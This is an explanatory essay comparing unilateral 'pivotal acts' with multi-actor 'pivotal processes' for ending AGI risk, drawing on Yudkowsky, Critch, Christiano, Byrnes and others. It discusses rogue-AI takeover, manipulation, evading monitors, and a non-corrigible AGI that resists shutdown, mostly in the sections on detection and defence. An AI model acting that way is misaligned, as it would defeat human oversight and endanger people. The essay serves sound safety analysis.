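# Pivotal processes as a lower-capability alternative to unilateral pivotal acts

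## What a pivotal act is, and the claim that no weak one exists

In AI safety, a pivotal act is a single intervention by one actor that decisively improves humanity's odds of surviving the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), typically by stopping every rival project from building it. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a pivotal process, many people, institutions and states together try to bring about an equally large change through treaties, monitoring and regulation. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, proposed this alternative in 2022 in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. Much of the dispute concerns how powerful an AI each approach needs. An AI that can stop all rivals by force can also do terrible harm if its goals are wrong. A pivotal process might need a far less powerful AI, but it might be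 too slow or let too many violators through.

Definitions of AGI vary. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* uses a common one, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People who write about pivotal acts worry about the step after that, superintelligence, which is AI far better than people at nearly everything. Such an AI could disempower or kill everyone if it pursued goals that nobody intended.

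The acute risk period is the time during which some project could build an AGI that does this. MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good future. Humanity first needs a stable period in which to work out, without haste, what it wants. The acute risk period has to end before then, and MIRI expected that ending it would take some new technology. The likeliest source was an AGI that carries out a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks. MIRI therefore wanted developers to aim for a "minimal aligned AGI". "Aligned" means roughly that the system reliably does what its makers intend, and "minimal" means that it has only the capabilities the job requires, since MIRI thought every extra capability would make alignment harder. So the search for the lowest sufficient capability began with the people who favoured pivotal acts, though their critics mostly think the minimum is lower.

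### A guarded term

Yudkowsky defined the term "pivotal act" on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas, and the forum LessWrong now hosts the entry, *Pivotal act*. The entry dates from 2015, according to Raemon's *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), but the term caught on only when MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. The definition covers actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". An earlier version also included catastrophes, but by late 2021 researchers used the term only for good events.

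AI development is like dealing from a deck of cards. Most of the cards are ordinary AI products, such as chess programs and voice assistants. A few are aces, which represent superintelligences, red for a good one and black for a fatal one. Humanity keeps dealing until it draws an ace or another card that stops the game. Dealing more ordinary cards does not help, because AI research continues and the aces are still in the deck. A card that changed the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, even though the dealing would go on. A card that slowed the dealing by 1%, or raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, would not be pivotal, even if it was welcome. By this standard, Arbital lists curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem about prime numbers) as non-pivotal.

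Yudkowsky calls the term "pivotal act" "guarded" because he expected people to stretch it. For example, a researcher with an AI safety grant might write about truck drivers who lose their jobs to robots, arguing that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Even if each link held, the paper would be only one small input among many. By contrast, an AI might scan the brains of fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. The copies could put decades or centuries of unhurried work into alignment while far less time passed for the rest of the world. They might fail, but the situation would be different in kind.

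This is awkward for a pivotal process, since a process consists of inputs into a pool. The entry's closest example is a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies, which Yudkowsky classes as borderline. One commenter on Raemon's post thought the whole frame was misleading, because engineers make a nuclear plant safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence, so that a failure in one place does not spread. Another replied that AGI is a new kind of event with its own dynamics, and that you can't tell from general lessons about complex systems when a case is an exception. Someone further down the thread remarked that many plans sound helpful but would not get us out of the acute risk period even if combined. That remark works as a test for any pivotal process, whose parts can each be small but must together be enough to do that.

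In the same thread, Raemon complained that people used "pivotal act" for anything that delayed AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter answered that such a delay can qualify if somebody has a way to use it. If a second plan would secure a good outcome given six more years, a six-year delay is enough. Without such a plan, the delay only postpones AGI. This matters for treaties, because a treaty's main benefit is delay.

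### Yudkowsky's argument in "AGI Ruin"

In 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. Several of its points combine into an argument that there are no weak pivotal acts. According to a reply to the forum question *Is this a weak pivotal act*, a "weak" act is one that is safe because the AI behind it is weak. The word does not mean politically mild. Yudkowsky calls an AI "passively safe" if it lacks the power to do great harm, whatever its goals, and gives a sponge as an example. He compares an AGI doing something pivotal to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators actively maintain the properties that keep it stable.

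As a set of premises, the argument goes like this:

1. The leading project does not stay alone for long. Two years after it gains the ability to destroy the world, five other actors have that ability too.
2. If all the powerful actors hold back together, they only postpone the problem, unless progress in both hardware and software halts across the whole Earth.
3. A pivotal act therefore has to stop every other project, including ones that do not exist yet.
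4. A weak pivotal act has to do this with an AI that is passively safe.
5. It also has to be something that people cannot already do without AI. Otherwise they could go and do it now.
6. The people behind rival projects do not want anyone to stop them, and they are about as capable as those who would try. Overcoming them takes an AI that can do things its makers could not have figured out.
7. An AI with that much ability is not passively safe.

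It follows that no weak pivotal act exists. The reasoning is roughly valid and depends mostly on the last two premises. Yudkowsky does not prove them, but says that there is no reason why a weak act should exist and that people have looked for one without success. The failed search is some evidence, but because people were looking for single acts, we learn much less from it about what a combination of measures could do.

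Yudkowsky has described what a weak pivotal act would look like if one existed. In September 2021, he and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without being dangerous. Ngo thought that it could become far better than people at proving theorems without having goals about the real world. Yudkowsky answered that if theorem-proving alone could save the world, he would drop everything else to research it. He imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory. An AI that had memorised a huge number of shallow proof patterns might be able to produce that proof safely.

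In the joke about the aliens, the AI is good enough and safe enough, but in real life a proof would not make such a large difference. A defender of weak AI therefore has to find a narrow superhuman skill that would. An obvious place to look is verification, meaning the way parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it.

### Why "burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky uses the example "burn all GPUs" to show how much power a pivotal act needs. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips on which developers train and run most AI. In the version he gave Ngo, an AGI builds self-replicating nanomachines that spread through the open air and melt GPUs everywhere. In *AGI Ruin* he calls this a mild overestimate of the power that a real pivotal act requires. He does not advocate burning GPUs. He thinks every act strong enough to work lies outside what politicians will currently discuss, so he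 chose an example that he could truthfully disown.

An AI that can design machines to hunt down chips all over the world is dangerous because it can also design machines to hunt down people. It would have to work in a messy environment that nobody can reproduce in a laboratory. Nobody could rehearse in the real world either, since the rest of the world would notice a failed attempt.

Yudkowsky's example at the weak end of the scale is using GPT-4 to improve public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. He grants that this would be "cool" but says it would not stop Facebook AI Research, his stock example of a laboratory whose leaders dismiss the danger, from destroying the world six months later. *AGI Ruin* only briefly discusses the wide range of possible acts between this and using nanomachines.

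### What AI would add to a treaty

A treaty that halts dangerous AI development everywhere would not be a weak pivotal act in Yudkowsky's sense, even if it stopped every project and needed no dangerous AI. This is because people could negotiate it without AI, through ordinary politics, and could start now.

Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists is therefore compatible with campaigning for a treaty, as MIRI now does. In 2021 he told Ngo that no pivotal act within human power seemed to exist. In 2023 MIRI changed course and made an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI one of its main objectives because, according to MIRI (2024), policymakers had begun to discuss extinction risk and meaningful regulation looked more likely than before. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* reports that by 2025, when Yudkowsky had co-written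 a book calling for a ban on superintelligence, he would call the book a success only if it led to an effective treaty.

Whether Yudkowsky's objection applies to a pivotal process depends on what AI adds to it. If AI adds nothing, the process is a diplomatic project, and the obstacles are interests and political will. Those obstacles may be smaller than people assume. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, notes that coordination against dangerous AI is commonly thought to be incredibly hard, and asks what exactly the difficulty is. If AI adds something essential, the objection applies, and someone has to explain why an AI that can contribute so much is safe.

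However, *AGI Ruin* moves from "you can't solve the problem right now" to a need for AI that does things "you could not figure out how to do yourself", and the second does not follow from the first. People understand many tasks that they still cannot do fast enough, on a large enough scale, or in a way that a rival state would trust. Examples include reading every line of a monitoring program for hidden flaws and inspecting a data centre without learning its owner's secrets. An AI that took on such work would supply labour and credibility, and its human users could follow what it was doing. We cannot tell from Yudkowsky's premises whether that would be enough to end the acute risk period, which is an empirical question.

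In 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team recorded their views of Yudkowsky's list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. They agreed that the acute risk period has to end but rejected the assumption that a few people must end it with one discrete, unilateral action. They disagreed among themselves about the claim that there are no weak pivotal acts. Of three who explained why they agreed with it, one had sudden, game-changing acts in mind, one assumed that the act must prevent any other AGI from coming into existence, and one added caveats about cooperation. Someone on the team also wrote that people, perhaps with help from narrow AI, could end the risk period without any AI having dangerous capabilities. These are the opinions of eight people at one company, given with little argument. But the team also listed the questions its members' answers depended on.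 Two that matter a great deal here are whether global cooperation is so hard that it would take powerful new technology to make it work, and whether AI will become useful for cooperation before or after it becomes capable of advanced deception.

The optimistic answer is the "sweet spot" that Carlsmith describes in *AI for AI safety* (March 2025), where AI systems can radically improve humanity's handling of the risk but cannot disempower humanity, given the defences in place. This is a looser condition than passive safety, since a system can be harmless because it is weak or because the world around it is well defended. Better cybersecurity would therefore widen the range of systems that are safe to use. Carlsmith adds that the sweet spot may begin at a lower level of capability for coordination than for alignment research, which would favour a pivotal process. He does not claim that the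 sweet spot certainly exists. AI might become dangerous before it becomes useful enough, or developers might race through the useful range too fast to benefit.

### Four capability levels and three questions

The rough scale below helps compare proposals that need very different levels of AI capability. It is only for sorting cases and is not established in the literature.

| Capability level | Example of a use |
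|---|---|
| No superhuman AI | Diplomats agree on a ban, and human inspectors count chips |
| AI superhuman at code, mathematics and analysis | An AI proves that the monitoring software on a chip has no flaw that a cheat could exploit |
| AI superhuman at persuasion and strategy | An AI plans a diplomatic campaign and talks reluctant governments into joining |
| AI able to overpower states | An AGI builds nanomachines that destroy every GPU |

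"Modestly superhuman AI" means AI that is better than experts at many intellectual tasks, such as code, mathematics and analysis, but unable to overpower states. Superhuman persuasion goes beyond this level, and *AGI Ruin* counts a system as lethally dangerous if it is clever enough to treat people as "manipulable machinery" and can communicate with them. A process that relied on an AI to argue states into a treaty would therefore face the same objection as a plan to burn GPUs with nanomachines, even though it would involve no physical destruction.

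AI systems also do not acquire skills one level at a time. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can build a system that drives red cars well but cannot drive blue ones, because whatever it learns for the first task also works for the second. If persuasion and analysis are that closely related, a developer who wants a system only for analysis may also get some ability to persuade. A proposal's place on the scale therefore shows what capabilities its task requires, but the system that carries out the task may have more.

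The first question about any proposed process is what the AI must be able to do, and whether an AI like that is safe to use. The second is whether there is enough time. Yudkowsky told Ngo that, in the best case, only a very few actors would have AGI for between three months and two years, and a process that begins after the first AGI has to finish within that window. A process that begins earlier has longer, but nobody knows how much longer. The third is whether the process prevents leaks, meaning dangerous projects that continue despite an agreement, through secrecy, non-membership or a gap in the rules. Yudkowsky's standard reply to partial measures is that if Facebook AI Research is stopped, "some eager open-source collaborative" destroys the world a year later. Leaks become more dangerous over time if better hardware and methods allow weaker and weaker actors to build AGI. A secret project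 too small to matter in the first year of a treaty could then be large enough to kill everyone in the tenth.

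## Critch's 2022 proposal: a defence built by many institutions

Critch wrote two posts about pivotal acts in 2022. In April, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, he argued that an AI company does harm by planning such an act, even if it never carries one out. In June, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he described the alternative he would prefer. The June post is short, and most of the detail on whether that alternative could work comes from the people who replied to it.

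Critch accepts much of Yudkowsky's view. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects continue after somebody builds a safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. He also quotes and endorses the passage of *AGI Ruin* in which Yudkowsky denies that weak pivotal acts exist. But he doesn't think it follows that the first group with a safe AGI should use it to destroy everyone else's hardware. If stopping all rivals alone takes a dangerous amount of power, he would rather nobody tried to do it alone.

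### The harm done by the plan itself

Critch objects to plans to shut down rivals "forcibly", meaning by methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication, even if they harm nobody physically. A company might hack its competitors and destroy their data, send tiny robots to wreck their chips, or generate media campaigns until the law closes them down. It might also demonstrate that it could do these things and then make demands.

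A company with such a plan has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Critch expects other institutions to notice and stop cooperating. The staff's sense of "us" weakens as the company grows and people leave for other employers, and a recruit who doubts the plan begins to seem like a potential traitor. If the team does get a powerful AI, its members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. In the June post, he adds that the chief executive also has to worry about employees, because someone who would break into other companies for the greater good might also walk out with a thumb drive and deploy an AGI against their own employer.

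Meanwhile, departing staff carry news of the plan to rival companies. The rivals fear for their property, and for their lives if a robot raid on a data centre goes wrong. That gives them a reason to reach AGI first and to take more risks on the way, which worsens the race the plan was meant to end.

Critch is predicting all this, and he gives no evidence from a company that tried such a plan. He says that the leading AI companies had no such plans, though he had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought they should. The argument about fear looks stronger than the one about staff, because it only requires rivals to believe that the plan exists. Armies seem to be a counterexample to the argument about staff, since they recruit people who are willing to destroy other people's property and mostly keep them in order. But armies answer to governments, and this difference matters to Critch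 too. He wants humanity to have tools for destroying hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI loose on the internet or a reckless national project, but he doesn't want AGI companies to build them.

### The "AI immune system"

Critch's example of a pivotal outcome is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure. A network of non-nuclear emitters also uses electromagnetic pulses, which are bursts of energy that disable electronics, to shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents.

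In the version Critch favours, several states and companies share the work. Some design the emitters and others install them in their own territory. He asks readers to assume that the finished system would make humanity safe, though he says it would need many more details to do so. He argues that the distributed route is safer because the change comes piece by piece, and more practical because it does not alarm everyone else or require staff who are willing to act like villains. He does not predict that states will manage the coordination.

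Critch does not say how capable the AI would have to be, but his proposal may lower the requirement. Yudkowsky argues that a pivotal act takes a very powerful AI because the people behind rival projects are about as capable as the people trying to stop them. That premise holds between two companies or two governments, but a government can send inspectors and then police to a company operating in its country without using any AI. If states supply the force and authority to stop companies within their borders, modestly superhuman AI might be enough for the rest.

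A commenter on the April post made nearly this point. The commenter argued that unlimited technical ability, enough to build an aligned superintelligence in a basement, would make political ability unnecessary, and vice versa. Any realistic plan needs some of both, and the less it has of one, the more it needs of the other. The commenter therefore wanted AI systems to be as weak as the job allows, just as a phone app should get only the permissions it needs. Critch liked this framing and remarked that the debate had presented a trade-off as an either-or choice.

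Critch also suggests a role for AI that requires no new ability from it. Before a company reaches AGI, it will probably build systems that do things influential outsiders had thought impossible. The company can show these systems to the outsiders, who can then help to regulate the technology. One reply was that people who favour pivotal acts know about this option but are much more pessimistic about whether evidence will move global institutions, and that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. The commenter who described the trade-off was a little more hopeful, arguing that a shock such as COVID-19 can change officials' priorities even though it doesn't make them smarter. People who have already built vaccine factories and met the regulators can then get a lot done quickly.

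### Emitters and the countries that refuse

The emitters seem to need the least from AI, since states already have weapons laboratories, armed forces and the legal power to seize equipment on their own soil. But one commenter under the June post, an engineer who writes as anonymousaisafety, doubted that the kind of "pulse emitter" Critch imagined exists. As far as the engineer knew, non-nuclear pulse weapons still use chemical warheads, in which case the network would in effect fire missiles at suspicious computers. The engineer also asked what a system based in the United States would do if it located a rogue AI in China or Russia.

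Yudkowsky raised the same problem more harshly. He asked who would run the emitters and monitor every computer in the world, what violence they would inflict on countries that refused monitoring, and whether the plan included drones to kill political leaders who objected. He wrote that he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to admit frankly that such things are scary. A vague proposal sounds less scary, but nobody can tell whether it is less scary until its author gives the details.

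This is a fair criticism of Critch's claim that a process would cause less alarm. A worldwide network has to cover countries that don't want it, and Critch does not explain how it would. Another commenter wondered whether any workable strategy could avoid measures that are currently politically unacceptable.

The criticism is weaker against the idea that a process needs less capable AI. Sanctions, blockades and air strikes are frightening, but states can carry them out without AI. Yudkowsky's questions show that an immune system gets its force from governments, with all their usual dangers, rather than from an AGI, as an act that burns all GPUs does. This works as long as the governments that join are much stronger than those that refuse. If a nuclear power refuses, the coalition has to persuade it, bargain with it or overpower it, and an AI that could make the difference in persuading or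 overpowering it would be well above the modestly superhuman level.

Somebody must also decide when to fire. If rogue AI spreads too fast for officials to meet and decide, they will be tempted to let software decide instead. Even unintelligent software is dangerous if it controls weapons that can disable hospitals and power stations, so low capability would not make this part of the network passively safe.

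### Recognising a rogue AI

State authority helps less with detection. A government can force data centre owners to admit monitors, but that authority doesn't help the monitors recognise a rogue AI.

The discussion under the June post began with a different worry, that attackers might hack the monitors. Yudkowsky had asked whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AI would rewrite the world's systems to withstand even Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts data in a memory chip by rapidly rereading nearby cells. The engineer replied that people can already build systems effectively impossible to hack without physical access. Such systems run fixed code from read-only memory, accept very few kinds of input, and use several separate computers that compare results.

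The engineer then sketched a monitoring network along these lines. A cluster of computers inspects internet traffic. Attackers can put anything into that traffic, so the design allows for them taking control of some of the computers. Each computer can report only by filling in the fields of a fixed form, which a separate device encrypts and sends to a supervising machine with no connection to the wider internet. Each computer also sends a regular signal, perhaps a hundred times a second, so that the supervising machine can detect a crash. A person reviews every alert before anyone acts on it.

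In the remaining case, a computer keeps sending its regular signal but raises no alarm, either because an attacker has taken it over or because it has failed to recognise a rogue AI. The network can therefore be no better than its method of detection. Neither the engineer nor the commenter pressing the point thought that "evidence of a rogue AI" described any definite behaviour.

The commenter set out four possibilities:

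- If the method is imprecise and quick to act, the network shuts down computers everywhere.
- If it is imprecise and slow to act, a rogue AI can go unnoticed.
- If it is precise and nobody ever updates it, its designers had to solve a very hard problem for good, without testing it on newer AI.
- If it is precise because engineers keep updating it, a rogue AI can attack the engineers and the updates.

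Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem. If a method monitoring 100 million machines wrongly flagged one in a million each day, it would cause 100 wrongful shutdowns a day, or a great deal of work for human reviewers.

How capable the detector has to be depends on what it is looking for. A modestly superhuman AI might well recognise a clumsy system that copies itself from server to server. An AGI trying to pass for an ordinary research project is much harder to spot, and as the commenter noted, it might gain a decisive advantage before it spreads at all. Governments could make detection easier by banning all large unlicensed computations, since inspectors would then only have to find big computers, without judging the software's intentions.

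### Hardening the internet in 2026

The other half of Critch's immune system, a far more secure internet, was speculative in 2022, but by 2026 there was some evidence about it. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in their software. In a May update, Anthropic said it had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects that support much of the internet.

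The model found flaws much faster than people repaired them. By May it had reported 6,202 flaws of high or critical severity in these projects. Five months into Project Glasswing, the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 fixes across 113 software projects in Anthropic's ledger of findings.

Some of the unfixed reports may not describe real vulnerabilities. VulnCheck questioned Anthropic's statement that 91.4% of its findings were genuine, because the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. A duplicate can be a real flaw that somebody else reported first, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds. But Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of the data-transfer tool curl, had a similar experience with five findings that Mythos reported in curl: three were false, one was a harmless bug and one was a vulnerability. Maintainers have to sort through such reports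 before they can repair anything.

Anthropic said in May, as quoted by devtake, that progress was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than by finding them. Large companies, which employ staff to fix their own products, coped better than the many open-source projects that depend on a few volunteers. According to Anthropic, a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number of patches, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

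This is mixed news for Critch's proposal. AI that cannot overpower a state can already do much of the technical work of hardening, and governments could help with the rest by paying maintainers and setting deadlines for vendors. But the work is slow and leaves gaps. A published patch doesn't protect a machine whose owner hasn't installed it, and attackers can use similar AI to search for the same flaws. An immune system that has to secure "the whole internet" before it works would take far longer than one that secures the most important data centres first.

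### More steps, and more chances to fail

Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, was glad that Critch had introduced pivotal processes but did not want people to stop discussing pivotal acts. He thought plans with many layers and actors would come to resemble Rube Goldberg machines, which are absurdly complicated. Each extra part can fail and makes it harder to see which part is supposed to save the world.

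The chance that a process with many necessary steps succeeds depends heavily on whether the actors can stand in for one another. Suppose, for illustration, that a process has ten necessary steps and that any one actor has a 60% chance of completing a given step. If *k* independent actors can each attempt every step, and one success per step is enough, the chance that all ten steps succeed is (1 − 0.4^*k*)^10. That is about 0.6% with one actor and 52% with three.

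| Who can do each step | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|
| One actor | 0.6% |
| Two independent actors | 17% |
| Three independent actors | 52% |
| Three actors, with a 10% chance at each step that something blocks all of them | 18% |
| Three independent actors for nine steps, but all three must succeed at the tenth | 12% |

Bensinger's worry is justified if each step depends on a single institution. With three institutions able to do each step, the process succeeds about half the time, but this makes the strong assumption that they succeed or fail independently. Three laboratories may use the same flawed detection method, and three governments may all back out when relations between the great powers worsen. If the three always succeed or fail together, the process is no more likely to succeed than with one institution per step.

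Backups also don't help with a step that everyone has to complete. Any of several countries could design a good emitter, but if one country refuses to install it, the others can't fill that gap from their own territory. Consent is usually such a step, which is why Yudkowsky's question about refusal is important.

One sort of dependence between the steps makes the process more likely to succeed. For example, a frightening accident that convinced every government at once would make all ten steps more likely. In the extreme case where a single event with a 60% chance decides all ten steps, the process succeeds 60% of the time even with no backups.

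A process with many sequential steps may also take too long. Ten consecutive three-month steps take two and a half years, longer than the window of three months to two years that Yudkowsky described to Ngo. Running backups in parallel doesn't add to this time, but starting a backup only after the first attempt has failed does.

Bensinger also objected to the delay, and accused Critch of conflating two meanings of "safer": less likely to cause a disaster, and less likely to be followed by one. When the US Food and Drug Administration blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the harm that bad tests could do, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Likewise, a careful AI company that adds committees and approvals makes itself less likely to destroy the world, but it also gives a careless company time to do so. Bensinger expected AGI to destroy the world within a few years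 of its invention unless a pivotal act or process came first, and he expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones even without the added delay.

He did support slowing down the whole field before then, so his objection applies to processes that mostly burden careful projects. A process that restrains careful and careless projects alike gives this advantage only to careless projects that escape it.

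### Disagreements about the frame

One commenter replied to Bensinger that thinking in terms of acts was itself the problem, because the idea of a pivotal act pushes people towards single, dramatic interventions and away from asking which small changes would together shift the balance. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, also considers the idea of a pivotal act misguided.

The commenter traced the dispute to two assumptions. People who expect AI to advance in sudden jumps tend to think that humanity's response must be sudden too, and people who think doom is likely by default are more willing to gamble. Bensinger rejected the second part. He saw a pivotal act as a specific solution to a specific problem rather than a desperate gamble. He estimated a roughly 2–5% chance that humanity's survival, if it happens, comes through a pivotal process. The commenter gave about the same chance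 to pivotal acts as people on LessWrong usually imagine them.

Another participant thought that a company's attitude to pivotal acts hardly mattered. A company that built an aligned, or at least obedient, AGI would ask it what to do. The AGI would then persuade the company to take the best course, whether that was acting alone or working with others, even if the company had planned otherwise. Rivals can foresee this, so the company's earlier intentions should not affect the race.

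This would be a good argument if everyone knew that the AGI's advice was trustworthy. A rival has no reason to assume so, and will still fear a company that has spent years announcing its willingness to destroy other people's hardware. The reply also assumes that people make the choice after AGI arrives. Someone in the thread pointed out that a process might succeed earlier, so that nobody builds autonomous AGI, or not until researchers have solved alignment.

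The participant granted this, but said Critch should then argue that states and companies can complete a pivotal process before any company can perform a pivotal act with AGI. The participant doubted that they could, and thought a Manhattan Project for alignment had a much better chance.

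## Christiano's alternative: many small contributions from aligned AI

Critch wanted to spread the work of ending the acute risk period across many institutions. Paul Christiano would also spread it out, but he relies more on AI to do it. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI on people's judgments of its answers. His June 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, agrees with much of Yudkowsky's list. He thinks powerful AI has a good chance of disempowering humanity, might do so in an abrupt coup, and could arrive before people agree that it is dangerous. But he considers the search for a pivotal act misguided, because no single act has to be decisive.

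Christiano names three ways aligned AI could reduce the risk from unaligned AI. It could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would need for explosive growth. Free energy means opportunities that nobody has taken yet. For example, a rogue AI might earn money from online work and copy itself onto badly protected servers. If well-behaved AI systems already do most of that work and have helped to secure the servers, the rogue AI has fewer ways to gain money and computing power.

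These contributions need very different levels of capability. Researchers can demonstrate deception in a fairly weak model, and modestly superhuman AI should be able to speed up alignment research. Using up free energy takes far more capability, because the aligned systems have to compete with the rogue AI. Christiano has written elsewhere that he wants aligned AI to run factories, write software and manage militaries about as well as unaligned AI would, so that people could compete with a smaller coalition that used unaligned AI freely. But an AI that manages a large country's military is not passively safe, so this part of the proposal works only if alignment research has already succeeded for very capable systems.

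### Overwhelming force and ordinary politics

Many of Yudkowsky's examples involve an AI company that gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning overwhelming hard power, and uses it for something limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. Christiano points out that the same power would let the company dictate a new world order. States would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. Critch worried mainly about how frightened rival companies would react, but states can also arrest people and send troops. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly governments would respond and how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret.

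Christiano would rather influence policy in the traditional way, though he doesn't expect this to be easy. Preventing people from building powerful AI takes a kind of international coordination that has often failed, even when the stakes were obvious and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. He says success still seems much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks survival is. That is a low bar, since Yudkowsky thinks humanity will almost certainly die. It is the right comparison for someone choosing between the two routes, but it doesn't show that policy will be enough. MIRI has since moved towards the political route.

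### Useful before dangerous

Christiano's alternative depends on AI becoming useful enough to help before it becomes too dangerous to use, the sweet spot that Carlsmith later described.

He gives several reasons to expect this order, mostly without detailed argument. AI should be able to make small contributions to research, by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes, well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can double that pace, it should also be able to speed up alignment research a great deal. Christiano also thinks AI could well become superhuman at research before it becomes superhuman at persuasion, because developers train it mainly for research, give it research tools and have many copies work together, while a system that tries to manipulate people often works alone. If he is right, modestly superhuman AI could do a lot of useful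 work before anyone has to worry about AI manipulating people.

Christiano grants that this doesn't make the problem go away. If people can't solve alignment, we need some reason to think that AI will.

A commenter on *AGI Ruin* objected that the list assumes AI systems are either too weak to help with alignment or strong enough to help but also certain to kill everyone by default, with nothing useful in between. Rob Bensinger replied that he did expect a jump from one kind to the other, but that Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need one, because AI can become dangerous before it becomes useful enough even if capabilities grow smoothly. He wanted people who disagreed to name something decisive that an AI could do before it became dangerous.

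Even if AI's usefulness and danger both grow smoothly, AI can become too dangerous to use before it is useful enough. Suppose both grow exponentially, and that AI is useful enough when usefulness reaches 100 and too dangerous to use when danger reaches 100. A quantity that starts at *s* and doubles every *d* years reaches 100 after *d* × log₂(100/*s*) years. In all three cases below, usefulness starts well ahead, at 10 compared with 2 for danger.

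| Usefulness doubles every | Danger doubles every | Useful enough after | Too dangerous after | Time to use it safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 months | 3.3 years | 5.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 12 months | 6 months | 3.3 years | 2.8 years | None |
| 6 months | 6 months | 1.7 years | 2.8 years | 1.2 years |

Both curves are continuous. In the second case, danger grows faster, overtakes usefulness and arrives six months early. In the third case, usefulness still comes first, but faster progress halves the time available, so a two-year process would no longer fit.

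If better defences doubled the level at which AI becomes too dangerous, from 100 to 200, AI would reach that level one doubling later. That is a delay of a year in the first case and six months in the other two, so the same improvement in defence gains less time when AI progresses faster. In the second case, the delay would only just close the gap.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed Christiano's post, gave two reasons to doubt his preferred order. She thinks goals may be much easier to specify for AI research than for alignment research, which would make it easier to train AI to do AI research. She also thinks AI may become good at improving itself earlier than it develops other abilities.

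In Kosoy's model, growth feeds on itself. The speed of progress is the square of the current level (*ẋ* = *x*²), so capability rises smoothly but reaches infinity at a definite date. A second approach, better suited to self-improvement, starts at a lower level but follows a steeper curve of the same kind, and developers use whichever approach is ahead. For example, if the old approach follows 1/(10 − *t*) and the new one follows 1/(3(6 − *t*)), with *t* in years, the new approach catches up in year 4. Capability doesn't jump at that point, but progress becomes three times as fast and the date of the explosion moves from year 10 to year 6, leaving two years instead of six. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a plan that has enough time according to every trend so far could still run out of time.

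### Defenders who have to obey the law

Even if aligned AI comes first and is as capable as its rivals, it may not be able to stop them. Byrnes (2022), an AGI safety researcher, argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that good AGIs would fail to defend the world in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, the good AGIs may lack resources, and people may not trust them enough to let them act. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve this.

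In a discussion of Byrnes's introductory series, the commenter Max Ra quotes a passage that lists some advantages of a rogue AGI. It can steal, lie and cause pandemics or blackouts, and it doesn't have to coordinate different groups of people. An AI that follows the law and waits for its owners' approval has none of these advantages.

Byrnes considers three drastic remedies. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI. They could build a friendly AGI that is not "corrigible", meaning it doesn't let people correct it or shut it down, and leave it to fight the bad ones. Or they could build a huge defence system after an AGI has caused a catastrophe. Byrnes thinks none of these is likely. The last two also need very powerful AI, so if he is right, Christiano's route has the same requirement as a pivotal act.

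otto.barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, work out the legal side. A private AI security company could do little outside its clients' own servers. An AI police force could act only after an offence, and only in its own country. An AI army or secret service could go further but might start a war. If a rogue AI could take over entirely by legal means, such as persuasion, the police could never intervene. On the other hand, a lawful AI can have money, staff, public credibility and the help of the authorities.

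How much protection these defences give together depends on whether an attacker must defeat all of them or only one. Suppose there are four, each of which works 90% of the time, independently of the others. If an attacker has to get through all four, it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. But if the four protect different things, such as computer networks and biological laboratories, and breaching any one is enough for a takeover, an attacker that tries all four succeeds 34% of the time. otto.barten and Martin recommend layers of defence but warn that one decisive breach could make the other layers irrelevant. They conclude that the balance between attack and defence is uncertain.

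They also observe that governments with enough political support can already block a dangerous project without using AI, before anyone deploys the project's AI. Without that support, a law-abiding AI can't block the project either, however capable it is. This seems to me the best answer to Byrnes, but it also limits what aligned AI can contribute on its own, since somebody still has to persuade governments to act.

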